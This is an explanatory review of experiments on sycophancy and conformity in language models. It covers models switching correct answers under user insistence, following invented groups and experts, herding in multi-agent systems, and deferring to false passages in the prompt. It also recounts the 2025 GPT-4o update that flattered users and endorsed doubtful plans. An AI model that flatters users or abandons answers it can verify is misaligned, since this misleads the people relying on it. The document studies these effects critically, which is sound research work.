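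The model then answered a shortened version of the question with four options. Next, the researchers suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its original answer. The table shows how often models switched, first when they were certain and then when they were unsure.

| | Medical diagnosis | Medical treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
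| Average of seven models | 29.0% / 39.6% | 24.5% / 35.1% | 10.1% / 37.6% | 16.2% / 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 16.3% | 5.5% / 21.9% | 13.9% / 29.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% / 48.2% | 24.3% / 54.5% | 7.0% / 77.2% | 10.0% / 53.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4% / 14.8% | 10.9% / 11.0% | 5.6% / 12.4% | 4.9% / 4.6% |

Uncertainty made nearly every model more likely to switch answers, as it does with people. The size of the effect varied widely, from a 70-point increase for Llama in economics to no increase for Olmo in business.

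Guo and colleagues correctly conclude that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by counting all switching as sycophantic, but the overestimate is small. In medical diagnosis, the models switched answers on 31.3% of all questions and on 29.0% of those where they were certain. In the other subjects, the two rates also differ by two or three percentage points. The models were certain about most questions, so uncertainty can't explain most of the switching.

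It is less clear whether the remainder is "pure sycophancy", as Guo and colleagues call it. A model that gives the same wrong diagnosis 100 times counts as certain here, and it may do well to reconsider when someone suggests another. The prompt in the main experiment was also neutral in tone. It asked the model to consider an alternative and re-evaluate the question, but didn't say that anyone believed the alternative. A model could take this as a hint that its answer was wrong, as a pupil does when a teacher asks "are you sure?", but it had no stated opinion to agree with.

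### Whether the model can check the claim

A better test of whether a model is abandoning an answer it could otherwise get right is to have it solve the problem without interference. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a much larger experiment. The researchers asked eight recent models 200 questions each, with extended reasoning switched off. After the first reply, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. The researchers excluded conversations in which the model had endorsed that answer before any pressure, then counted how often it endorsed the answer at the end.

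| Kind of question | Share of conversations in which models ended up endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where several clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested political questions | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

A user who insists that the capital of France is Lyon would thus almost never persuade these models. Insistence worked more often on puzzles when the user's answer was harder to refute. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same puzzle, with the same list of clues. In one question, a single clue contradicted the user's answer, while in the other the model had to combine at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues to rule it out. All eight models gave way more often on the harder question, and their overall rate reached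 48.0% when refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues.

Most of this was what Yang and colleagues call deference, in which a model follows the user on a problem it can't solve. They call it a flip when a model gives up an answer it can reach. On puzzles that a model reliably solved in its other conversations, it adopted the user's wrong answer only 3.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% on puzzles it could rarely or never solve. Deference is roughly the right response in the two-option example. If you have no idea of the answer and someone confidently offers one, you lose little by accepting it, although it would be better to say that you haven't been able to check.

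The 3.5% is far below the 10% to 29% rate at which Guo's models switched answers when certain. The gap could be partly because Yang's models are mostly newer and larger, and partly because her group counted a puzzle as solvable only if the model's answers were correct, whereas Guo's group required only that they be consistent. Some of the "pure sycophancy" in Guo's data may therefore have come from models that were consistently wrong or had never worked the answer out.

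Yang and colleagues then reran two models with reasoning set to its maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 went from solving 69.9% of the harder puzzles to all of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24.4% to 98.1%. Neither adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning question. Some of Claude's longest replies ran out of space before giving an answer, so its improvement is a little less certain. If these models had been giving way mainly to please the user, extra reasoning should have made less difference, since the user was just as insistent as before.

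In some conversations, the user pushes the model to endorse a personal choice, and no fact settles whether the choice is right. Grok 4.3 went along in 38.6% of these conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 99.5%. Some of this endorsement may be harmful, but some of it is probably just respect for the user's right to decide. Friends often give in too when asked for the third time, but none of these experiments measured how often.

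Yang and colleagues estimate that the kind of question explains about 3.5 times as much of the variation in yielding as the choice of model does, and more than 50 times as much as the style of pressure. These ratios depend on the questions they chose, which range from capital cities to life decisions. The ratios would shrink if all 200 questions were about established facts, since hardly any model gave way on those.

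### Which kinds of pressure work

The results only partly support the idea that models, like people, pay more attention to an expert than to an ordinary user, and more to a good argument than to a bare claim.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that reason about images, using questions about clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical diagrams and photographs of people. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers asked the question again with a wrong answer added to the prompt in one of five ways. The models then adopted the wrong answer at the following rates, averaged across all five models.

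| How the user presented the wrong answer | Share of answers that changed to it |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 57.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 45.1% |
| Appeal to what other people think | 39.8% |
| User's own belief | 30.2% |
| User's strong conviction | 24.0% |

A bare assertion swayed the models more than an appeal to an expert or a consensus did. Expressing strong conviction swayed them least, although Islam and colleagues found that rewording the prompts changed the order of the weaker kinds of pressure, while bare assertion and expert authority stayed at the top. One possible explanation is that a model treats a bare assertion as part of the information supplied with the question, whereas "I believe" or "I'm certain" marks the claim as somebody's opinion, which could be wrong. People make this distinction too, but it would be surprising if they found an unsupported claim more convincing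 than the same claim from an expert.

The high rates partly reflect how little some of the models knew. The models yielded most on the pathology questions, which had yes-or-no answers. Before the user disagreed, the five models got only 79 to 99 of the 150 right, and guessing would get about 75. Many of the correct answers they later abandoned may therefore have been lucky guesses, and a model that is guessing has good reason to change its answer when a user disagrees.

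Citing an expert may make models more likely to switch answers when the user is tentative, but not when the user already asserts the answer firmly. Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched more often when the suggestion came from an attending physician or a panel of senior economists than when the user merely believed it, and Islam's figures also show that an expert adds something to a tentative "I believe". In Yang's experiment, where the user asserted the wrong answer firmly, adding an appeal to authority or another fallacy made no model more compliant on average. Plain repetition of the wrong answer succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals.

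Repetition itself had little effect after the first attempt. In Yang's data, 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation began right after the first push. The models therefore behave less like someone whom persistence gradually wears down and more like someone who reconsiders once, on first hearing the other answer. (What repeated rejection does to a model's tone is a separate matter.)

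The quality of an argument matters more than how it is presented. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on counterintuitive probability problems such as the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant must decide whether to switch doors. When the researchers added a wrong answer to each problem as the user's own opinion, accuracy fell by 11% relative to the models' earlier scores. It fell by only 7% when they also gave a fallacious justification they had written themselves, but by 34% when they used a justification that another language model had produced while getting the problem wrong.

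A weak argument may even have helped the models by exposing the error, but a plausible one made their answers much worse, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly prevent this. In Yang's puzzles, by contrast, reasoning removed the problem entirely. A model can check the user's answer to a logic puzzle against each clue, but these probability problems are designed to make the wrong reasoning seem right, and a model that reads a fluent version of it may follow it. Avena and colleagues had only 20 such problems, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but the gap between 7% and 34% is large.

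People also get these probability problems wrong, and the researchers chose wrong answers that people tend to reach by intuition. They didn't test whether people are equally vulnerable to a plausible wrong explanation, though they may be, judging by how people argue about the Monty Hall problem.

### How preference ratings can reward agreement

Most explanations of sycophancy start with post-training. Developers commonly ask people to compare two replies and choose the better one. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Suppose raters can't tell which of two medical explanations is correct, but choose the one that agrees with the user slightly more often. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher, and training favours agreement even when the user is wrong.

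In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found evidence for the first part of this process in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed that five AI assistants were sycophantic across several tasks. They also found that people in existing human ratings were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's stated views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

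In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed doubtful plans, then began withdrawing it within days. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and none of the tests used to decide the launch specifically measured sycophancy.

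More recent work supports the general mechanism. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result from the same year, in which Shapira and colleagues show that optimising for a learned reward amplifies agreement when the reward favours agreeing with users over correcting them.

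Preference training is a better explanation for some of the experimental results than for others. It could easily explain why models endorse personal choices so readily, and why models from different companies behave so differently on contested political questions, where DeepSeek V4 Flash endorsed the user's position in 51.4% of conversations and Grok 4.3 in 0.4%. It doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4o and the Gemma models overreacted to an adviser in Kumaran's experiment, because the adviser was another language model and the user had expressed no view. Kumaran and colleagues also point out that a model trained to be agreeable should overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but the models they tested overweighted only disagreement. They still think preference training may have made the models too deferential in general, and suggest repeating the experiment on models without it.

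Guo and colleagues attribute yielding under certainty to post-training, but they tested only assistant models and leave a comparison with base models to future work. Without that comparison, the behavior could equally come from pretraining, because in written conversations a person who is told "consider this other answer" has often made a mistake.

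## When a group disagrees: conformity experiments

Several people who reach the same answer independently are less likely to be wrong than a single user who objects, so a sound reasoner should usually give a group more weight. But people sometimes follow a group even when they can see that it is wrong. Psychologists call any move towards a group's answer "conformity", and most researchers who look for it in language models start from a 1950s experiment.

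### Asch's lines

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Solomon Asch (1955) seated a student among six to eight others and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. In the group, 123 students gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while a few did so on nearly every round.

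Adding people to the majority made a difference only up to about three or four.

| People giving the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's errors | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

When one other person in the room gave the right answers, students followed the majority only a quarter as often. Errors also fell, to 9%, when that person instead chose a line even further off than the majority's. Asch also made the majority's error larger and larger, hoping to find a point at which everyone would reject it. Students went along less often, but some still did when the lines differed by seven inches.

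The result has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. In their own version, with 210 people at the University of Bern, the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers. They also asked about political issues, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found 38% conformity.

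### Two reasons to follow a group

People yield to a group for the same two reasons they yield to a single person. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called it informational influence when people yield because the group may know better, and normative influence when they yield to fit in or avoid conflict, whatever they privately think.

Asch's interviews suggest that students conformed for both reasons. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others said that they hadn't wanted to spoil his results, or took their disagreement as a sign of some personal defect that they had to hide. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present their classic studies, adds that such an artificial task can produce real uncertainty as well as fear of disapproval.

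Informational influence makes sense for a language model, since other people's answers are evidence for it too. Normative influence is harder to explain, because a model answering a one-off prompt has nobody to fit in with. But it could have learned from human writing that people in meetings tend to go along with each other.

### Ten sentences and an invented group

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, looked for a task as natural to a model as judging lines is to a person. They chose fill-in-the-blank sentences like those on an American college entrance test. In one, hikers keep going on a hard climb because they have heard about the ______ view from the summit.

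Six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received ten such sentences. Each model first filled in each blank 100 times, and words that appeared at least five times counted as its preferred words. Another model then suggested words that had never appeared, at three distances in meaning from the tested model's most frequent answer.

The model was then given a multiple-choice question with two of these words and two fillers as options. It answered 100 times alone, then 100 times for each group size, after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 "other participants" had all picked whichever of the two words it chose less often alone. The researchers invented these participants. Every trial was a new conversation, so no answer could influence the next.

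The table shows how far the choices moved when the model chose between its favourite word and each of the others. The examples are for GPT-6 Sol, whose favourite for the hikers' view was "breathtaking".

| The group's word | Example | Average shift with ten participants | Questions with a significant increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another preferred word | spectacular | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Not produced, near in meaning | astonishing | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
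| Not produced, medium | impressive | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Not produced, far | obstructed | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

Some choices changed abruptly in ways the averages don't show. GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when alone, but chose it 99 times out of 100 after two participants had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group's choice on one sentence, about an almost empty gallery. It chose "deserted" 43% of the time when alone, but 2% of the time when five participants recommended it.

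On average, the shifts grew as the group grew to five participants, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. This looks like Asch's plateau, although the researchers didn't test groups of three or four, where his curve flattened. A plateau also makes sense without social pressure, because a tenth identical answer adds little if all ten share a source. In some cases the larger group was less effective. With five participants, GPT-6 Sol moved 60 points towards calling a calm surgeon "collected" instead of "composed", but with ten it moved only 10. Asch stopped the experiment whenever a student became suspicious. Ten identical answers might look suspicious to a model too, but nobody has tested this explanation.

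A single participant moved the models 22 points towards another preferred word, whereas a single opponent hardly affected the students in Asch's experiment. The models didn't move towards words with a clearly different meaning, but Asch's students often accepted lines that were clearly too long or too short.

### What a missing word can show

A model that switches to "spectacular" isn't making a mistake, whereas a student in Asch's experiment who picks the wrong line has to contradict what they can see. The comparison with Asch therefore depends mostly on the far words, such as "full" for a gallery that the sentence implies was almost empty. On those words, the models were more independent than people.

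But the group may have influenced the model even when the measured shift was zero. Suppose a group multiplies the odds of a word by 20. A word with an even chance rises to 95%, while a word with one chance in 10,000 rises to about 0.2% and would usually not appear in 100 trials. Asch's students also started with an error rate close to zero, but it rose to 37%, so the difference between models and people is probably real.

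Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call movement towards a preferred word informational and movement towards a new word closer to normative. They use the terms only as labels, and the second doesn't fit well, because somebody who hears a good synonym they hadn't thought of may adopt it because it is good. When the model had produced neither the near word nor the medium one, it still moved 43 points from one towards the other. Its movement seems to depend on whether the group's word is a reasonable choice among those on offer.

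### Groups that are wrong about facts

Factual questions are a better test of whether models resist a plainly wrong group. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models three kinds of yes-or-no questions, 300 of each kind, and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The group's answer was right about half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had given it.

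| | Reading comprehension | Several steps of reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group (range over the four models) | 10–12% | 4–11% | 13–38% |
| Nine other language models | 16.0% | 15.5% | 38.7% |
| Nine experts | 36.5% | 39.0% | 63.9% |

Friends had about the same influence as other models. Like Asch's lines, the reading questions can be answered from what is shown, because the prompt includes the passage that settles the answer. On those questions, nine friends or nine other models raised errors by only about five points, while nine experts raised them by about 25. Asch's majorities, who were ordinary students, raised errors by about 36 points.

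*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports much larger effects. The study tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions about science, logic and common misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then read the answers of six invented colleagues and answered again, with its first answer still visible. In a split group, three colleagues gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

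| Model | Correct answers abandoned, split group | Correct answers abandoned, all six wrong | Wrong answers corrected, split group | Wrong answers corrected, all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

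Models sometimes follow a group to a wrong answer, so the zero for far words is not a general rule. Three of these four models conformed more often than Asch's students. But all four are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and some of their correct first answers were probably lucky guesses. The six models in the sentence experiment are much more capable, and an unsuitable word is easier to reject than a wrong answer to a hard question. Testing those six models on these 2,500 questions would show which difference matters more.

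Qu and colleagues conclude that a wrong group misleads models much more than a right group helps them. Compared with the split group, a unanimous wrong group raised harmful changes by 47 points, while a unanimous right group raised helpful ones by only 19. The comparison is lopsided, however, because the correct answer already had three votes in the split group and no wrong answer had more than one. The finding looks weaker without that baseline. When the models had started with a wrong answer, they moved to the group's answer 51.5% of the time if it was right and 56.8% of the time if it was a different wrong one. They seem to have followed unanimous groups at a similar rate either way. (As Qu and colleagues note, the questions that models first got wrong were also likely harder.)

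The split group is also roughly comparable to Asch's experiments with an ally. The models abandoned correct answers a quarter as often when the group was split as when it was unanimous, and Asch's students showed the same reduction when they had an ally. The match is partly coincidence, because the split group gave the model three allies instead of one and divided the opposition.

When the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate of harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, averaged over prompts that did and didn't give the colleagues job titles. But it also made the models less likely to accept a correction.

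### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj then presented the tested model with conflicting answers from one person and one language model, and looked at the cases in which it changed the answer it had given alone. When the person was an expert, 81% to 95% of these changes were towards the expert's answer, depending on the kind of question. When the person was a friend, only 28% to 40% were towards the friend's answer, and the rest were towards the other language model's. The tested models therefore seem to favour expertise rather than people as such. A language model introduced as an expert would have made a useful comparison.

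People also listen more to experts. This is sensible because experts are usually right, though the experts here were right only half the time. Bajaj and Tiganj interpret language models' deference to experts as learned, not as a response to social pressure. On their view, the models learned either that the word "expert" signals strong evidence or that one should defer to experts.

Job titles had less effect in the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Calling one colleague a team leader or research director raised the rate of harmful changes in split groups from 15.6% to 20.6%. The researchers also report that models followed titled colleagues about 30 percentage points more often when there were five of them than when there was one. But everyone without a title gave the opposite answer in that test, so five titled colleagues were also a majority of five to one, and the increase may have little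 to do with their titles.

A preference for human experts can also disappear when a model has to act on it. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw evidence of how well each performed and had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm. They favoured the algorithm least when the task was predicting heart disease, and even then they chose it 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now old.

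### Do models also conform to fit in?

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to remove informational influence by asking a question with no right answer. A group of 20 has to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The researchers give the model a "private preference" for one fruit and tell it that several other members prefer the alternative. They also tell it that the ballot is either secret or named and visible to the whole group.

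The others' opinions are identical in both versions, so they provide the same evidence about fruit. If the model follows them more often when the vote is public, the extra conformity should be normative. Bito and colleagues used the same method to test two other social pressures and, for comparison, one source of information.

| What the prompt adds | Models that followed the group more often |
|---|---|
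| The vote is public | 4 of 6 |
| The vote is public and will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The vote is public and the model will keep working with these people | 4 of 6 |
| The others have seen the room's wall colour and lighting | 5 of 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these additions. Llama 3.1 70B already followed the group every time when the vote was public, so the prospect of working together could not make it conform more often. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote but reacted strongly to a performance review.

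The design separates the two kinds of influence better than most, because it changes only one sentence and keeps the evidence about fruit the same. It supports the claim that several models conform more under conditions in which people do, but it doesn't show that a model wants acceptance. The prompt describes an employee whose colleagues are watching, and a model that predicts what such an employee would do will vote for the banana. We should expect this if models learn to simulate characters, as Marks and colleagues propose. The mention of a performance review also comes close to telling the model how to vote.

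The 120 repetitions per condition are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bito and colleagues ran most of the models at or near temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give almost the same answer every time. The repetitions therefore provide little evidence about whether the result would hold for another question, and the researchers describe only the question about the fruit.

A stricter test would separate the people who give their opinions from the people who see the vote. Suppose four colleagues recommend the banana but never see the model's vote, while a manager who prefers apples does see it. Someone trying to fit in should choose the apple to please the manager, but a model that becomes more agreeable whenever the prompt mentions an audience would still choose the banana.

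Bito and colleagues also examined Llama 3.1 70B's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text, each producing a long list of numbers. They compared how these numbers changed when the vote became public with how they changed when the others had seen the room. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms. However, one added sentence is about ballots and the other is about wall colour, so the changes would probably differ for that reason alone, whether or not the model conformed.

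### Are sycophancy and conformity the same tendency?

A model that gives way to one insistent user might also give way to a group. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, propose that a single mechanism causes both. They measured how often 15 models accepted a false answer from an authoritative user and how often they accepted one from three agreeing agents. Models that gave way more to the user also tended to give way more to the group, but one rate accounted for only about 31% of the variation in the other. This is modest evidence, because there were only 15 models and several came from the same families. The correlation could also have a simpler cause, since models that are less sure of their answers would give way more in both situations.

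Their explanation is that a social signal, *S*, competes with the model's knowledge, *I*, and that the model complies when *S* is larger. They calculate both from the scores, *L*, that the model gives to the right and wrong answers, with and without social pressure:

*S* = *L*(wrong, pressure) − *L*(wrong, no pressure)

*I* = *L*(right, no pressure) − *L*(wrong, no pressure)

In three small models, a straight line on a graph of *S* against *I* correctly separated compliance from resistance in 73% to 90% of cases. Zhang and Chen take this as strong support, but much of it follows from the definitions. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

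*S* − *I* = *L*(wrong, pressure) − *L*(right, no pressure)

A model gives the wrong answer under pressure when that answer scores higher than the right one. So *S* > *I* is nearly another way of saying that the model complied, except that it uses the right answer's score from before the pressure.

Zhang and Chen also report that pressure from a group and pressure from a single user shift the models' internal activity in a similar direction. In InternLM3 8B, though, one shift ran mainly along the first axis of their plot and the other along the second, so the two were closer to perpendicular than parallel. Qwen2.5 7B was also much more susceptible to a group than to a single user. The two tendencies probably overlap, but these results don't show that they are the same.

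### When models follow each other

All of these groups were fictitious. When software lets models see each other's answers, an answer that one model gives to conform becomes evidence for the next. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent was a copy of a model with an invented personality and musical taste. It picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

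For each model, one population of 1,440 agents made its choices without seeing anyone else's. Sixteen populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song already had, and half of these populations also saw the songs ranked by popularity. All the populations started with no recommendations, so differences between them had to come from chance early choices that later agents copied.

The design follows the 2006 Music Lab study, in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. There, too, showing earlier downloads made success more unequal and less predictable. The models' recommendations moved further from their independent choices than people's did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions. On average, they moved about nine times as far when agents saw only the counts and four times as far when they also saw a ranking. With a ranking, GPT-5 came close to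 the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. More capable models generally herded less.

Hashemi and colleagues use the human data only as a qualitative benchmark. People in the Music Lab could listen to the songs, while the agents had only titles and lyrics. Agents that run on the same model also tend to behave similarly, even with different personalities, so they may copy an early favourite more uniformly than people would.

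## When documents or premises contradict what the model learned

Models often encounter errors that nobody in the conversation is defending, such as a mistake in a web page returned by a search or a wrong equation in a maths problem. The model then has no user to please and no group to fit in with, so social explanations for accepting the error mostly don't apply. Experiments with such errors measure how much weight a model gives to text in the prompt compared with its learned knowledge.

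### The standard experiment

Researchers first record a model's learned answer to a question, then add a passage that contradicts it and ask again. Suppose a model names Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. The next prompt begins with a sentence stating that Sofia Coppola directed it, then repeats the question. The model can follow the passage, keep its learned answer, or do neither, perhaps by pointing out the disagreement. If it follows the passage on 70 of 100 such questions and keeps its learned answer on 25, its follow rate is 70% and its hold rate is 25%.

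Two early studies reported seemingly conflicting results. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models tested kept the learned answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

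Jeripity Venkata reports a gap of 49 percentage points, but that figure subtracts a hold rate from a follow rate. A hold rate of 47% allows a follow rate of at most 53%, so the gap between the follow rates is still at least 43 points. He attributes it to coherence. If somebody changes only the director's name, the rest of the passage may still describe Nolan's career, and the model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch contains no such clues.

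That is plausible, but he did not test it by varying coherence. In his own experiment, a single blunt sentence with no supporting detail made models give the wrong answer almost every time. A passage can therefore mislead a model without being fluent, though the absence of clashing details may still matter. The two early studies also used models of different generations. Longpre's models predate ChatGPT, and developers have since trained models to use whatever text a user provides. Testing one current model on all three kinds of passage about the same facts would resolve much of this uncertainty.

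### Famous facts, earlier answers and instructions

The more useful part of Jeripity Venkata's study compares how models answered under different conditions. He sorted his 450 questions by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page, which is a rough guide to how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

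| Model | Sentence alone, obscure / famous facts | After giving its own answer, obscure / famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

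All five models followed the false sentence less often after they had given their own answer, though Gemini's rate barely changed. The drop was larger for famous facts. Kumaran's group likewise found that a model tends to keep its earlier answer when that answer is visible to it. But in the five-model comparison, the prompt that included the model's answer also said that a new source disagreed. The prompt with the false sentence alone had no such warning, so the warning may explain some of the drop.

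The experiment was also supposed to use facts that the models knew, but without any document they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. On the rest, following the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another. The models were presumably right more often about famous facts, so some of the apparent effect of fame may come from having the right answer. In a related condition, Llama followed the false sentence 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. The other four models showed no clear difference.

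Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini changed their behaviour almost completely when told to use their own knowledge, so they can usually still produce their learned answer when they repeat the false sentence. They may be treating the prompt as a reading test. A pupil who reads that Sofia Coppola directed *The Dark Knight* and is then asked who directed it might well write "Coppola" to get the mark. Follow rates close to 100% are therefore weak evidence of gullibility. This explanation fits DeepSeek and Llama less well, because they gave the false answer in more than half of cases even after the prompt had told them not to rely on the document.

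Models may follow the instruction less reliably when the document is more plausible. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. GPT-5.5 did far better with Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence contradictions, though his prompt also warned that the document could be wrong.

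None of these studies put the same questions to people. The nearest human finding is the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes it seem more accurate. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes that knowing the relevant fact does not reliably protect people from this effect. A single false sentence can also mislead models that know the relevant fact, but the models were answering questions about a text, while people in illusory truth studies rate whether claims are true.

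### Plausibility, order and the number of sources

Models reject absurd claims more easily, as one would expect of people. Some of the sentences that Llama resisted were impossible, such as the claim that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. ConflictBank, a large study summarised in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), found that models were more confused by contradictions that seemed reasonable and close to what they had learned. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) tested ChatGPT and two smaller models and found that false statements were also more effective when they named a credible source.

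Researchers can also ask models directly whether a passage is false. In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with passages of about 500 words that contradicted a fact from Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4o identified 91.4% of them as misinformation when it knew the fact and 88.2% when it didn't. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 19.2% and 16.9%. Across 12 models, knowing the fact raised detection of these simple factual errors by only 2 to 13 percentage points.

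A model that flagged every passage as misinformation would score 100% on this measure. Qwen2.5 3B flagged 73.5% of false passages about facts it had learned, while the larger Qwen2.5 7B flagged 14.2%. The two models probably differ in how readily they flag any passage, so we would also need to know how often they flag true passages to compare how well they detect false ones.

When a model is given several documents, their order and balance affect its answer. ConflictBank found that larger models favour whichever evidence comes later. Jeripity Venkata cites work from 2022 in which models given 50 to 100 passages relied on memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time. He also reports that when two passages disagreed, Xie's models favoured the one that matched what they had learned. Psychologists would call this confirmation bias in a person, but some preference of this kind is sensible, because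 a source that agrees with something you have good reason to believe is more likely to be right.

Models also change their positions on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models human-written arguments about contentious American issues, and all nine changed position on many of them. The arguments occasionally backfired. For example, Llama 3.1 8B moved 12.2% towards supporting a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against it.

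### Reasoning from false premises

In a logic problem, the reasoner is supposed to accept the premises and set aside what they know, which people find difficult. For example, this argument is invalid: all birds lay eggs, ducks lay eggs, and therefore ducks are birds. It sounds fine because ducks are birds, but the flaw is obvious if you replace ducks with turtles. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable "belief bias". In a well-known 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. They also rejected many valid arguments whose conclusions they didn't believe.

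Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave people and several language models the same problems in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Both were more likely to judge a syllogism valid when its conclusion was believable. This is one of the better matches between models and people, since the problems were identical and the bias was in the same direction. But those models all date from 2023 or earlier. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, mention a separate study in which human-like errors on reasoning problems largely disappeared in larger models that worked step by step, so belief bias may have faded in the same way.

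The bias is also the reverse of the film director result. In that case, the models followed a sentence in the prompt over what they had learned, but here their learned knowledge affects their answers on a task that requires ignoring it. A general tendency to rely on the context, or on learned knowledge, would not produce both results.

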